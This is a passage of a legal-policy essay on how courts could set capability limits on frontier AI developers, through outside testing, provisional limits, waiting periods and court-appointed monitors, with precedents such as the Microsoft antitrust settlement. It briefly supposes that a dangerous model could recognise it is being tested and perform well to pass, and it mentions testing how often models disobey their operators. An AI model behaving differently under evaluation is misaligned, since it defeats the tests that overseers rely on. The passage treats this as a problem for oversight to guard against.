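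The judge can reduce this problem by having the outsider take the measurements and leaving the decision to the court. For example, the order could require the outsider to report whether a model can break into a defended network without help, and how often it disobeys its operators. The judge would then hear both sides and decide, based on those results, whether the company may proceed. This would be slower than a simple approval, and each new model might need its own hearing, but a company with good results would have good reason to bring them to court quickly.

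### Making someone else propose a figure

A judge could instead order a developer to propose a limit, explain it, and defend it against the plaintiffs' experts. The developer knows its models best, and Chayes observed that defendants often draft the orders they must follow.

An AI company would naturally propose a limit that it did not expect to reach, and rivals that might not be in court could then exceed that limit. Still, it would be hard for the companies to claim that no limit is possible, because Pachocki has named a measure and Anthropic has named a compute threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want the industry to agree on limits and to require safeguards before each step up. A judge could ask OpenAI what those limits should be, compare the answer with its internal documents, and adopt the plaintiffs'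 figure if the company refused to give one.

Asking a court to order the legislature to choose the number is much less promising in the United States. The German and South Korean courts relied on constitutional duties to protect people from future harm, and American courts have generally not recognised a comparable duty. A European plaintiff might do better under the Convention, but would have to persuade judges that the threat from AI is as real and as well documented as climate change was. The Dutch government had already accepted most of the climate science, whereas governments have endorsed nothing for AI as specific as a 25 percent emissions cut.

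### A provisional limit that can rise

The last option is for a court to set a temporary limit, appoint someone to gather evidence, and revise the limit as the evidence comes in. The Trail tribunal did this with smelter smoke. For example, a court could hold a company's AI at its present capability and allow the next increase only after outside tests.

A court could not safely find an AI limit by trial and error, as the tribunal did, but it could set a provisional limit that starts at a level people already live with and rises only after good test results. Most mistakes would then delay a useful model rather than release a dangerous one. A dangerous model may still produce good results if it recognises that it is being tested, so the court should raise the limit in small steps that it can reverse. It should also allow for error in the capability index. With a margin of several points, a limit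 of 180 would require extra checks from perhaps 175.

The company and its customers would bear the losses from a delay, and California normally requires a private plaintiff who wins a temporary injunction to post security in case the order proves wrong. Few nonprofits could cover the losses of even one frontier developer. The state does not have to post security, so Attorney General Bonta would be a more practical plaintiff.

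A judge could also order a waiting period instead of a capability limit. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that a company wait after finishing a powerful model before using it to build the next one. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Checking a date is much easier than measuring perplexity, and a waiting period would give testers a fixed amount of time to find problems, though it would not show that the model was safe.

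### Who could monitor the order?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, outside specialists with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators can test internal models before release. A judge who appointed them as monitors would save months of searching for qualified people and negotiating access.

But their present agreements would not suit a court well. The companies invited the evaluators, can redact some confidential findings, and could presumably end the arrangement. Employees might also be less willing to talk to an evaluator who may have to testify against their company. The judge would need to appoint the monitor separately, with a duty to the court, access that the company could not withdraw, and the right to report everything to the judge under seal. The company could pay, as the Ducktown smelter paid for McGill's inspection, but the court should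 control the fee.

The 2002 settlement of the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft offers a precedent. It created a technical committee of three software experts, with offices at Microsoft and access to its source code. The government and Microsoft each chose one member, and those two chose the third. But the settlement barred the members from testifying and kept their findings out of any enforcement hearing. That probably made Microsoft's engineers more open with them but violations harder to prove. For a frontier model, a court would more likely want the findings in evidence, at least when they concern a limit the company may have broken.

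Auditors who work under a statute have firmer authority, since the company cannot send them away. The EU AI Act, for example, lets the Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But a statutory audit may not test whether the company obeyed the court's order. If a company's safety framework doesn't include a compute limit, an auditor could find that the company fully complied with the framework even though it exceeded the court's limit. The judge could use the audit as evidence and appoint a smaller team to answer the remaining questions, such as how much reinforcement learning the company did and which model it started from.
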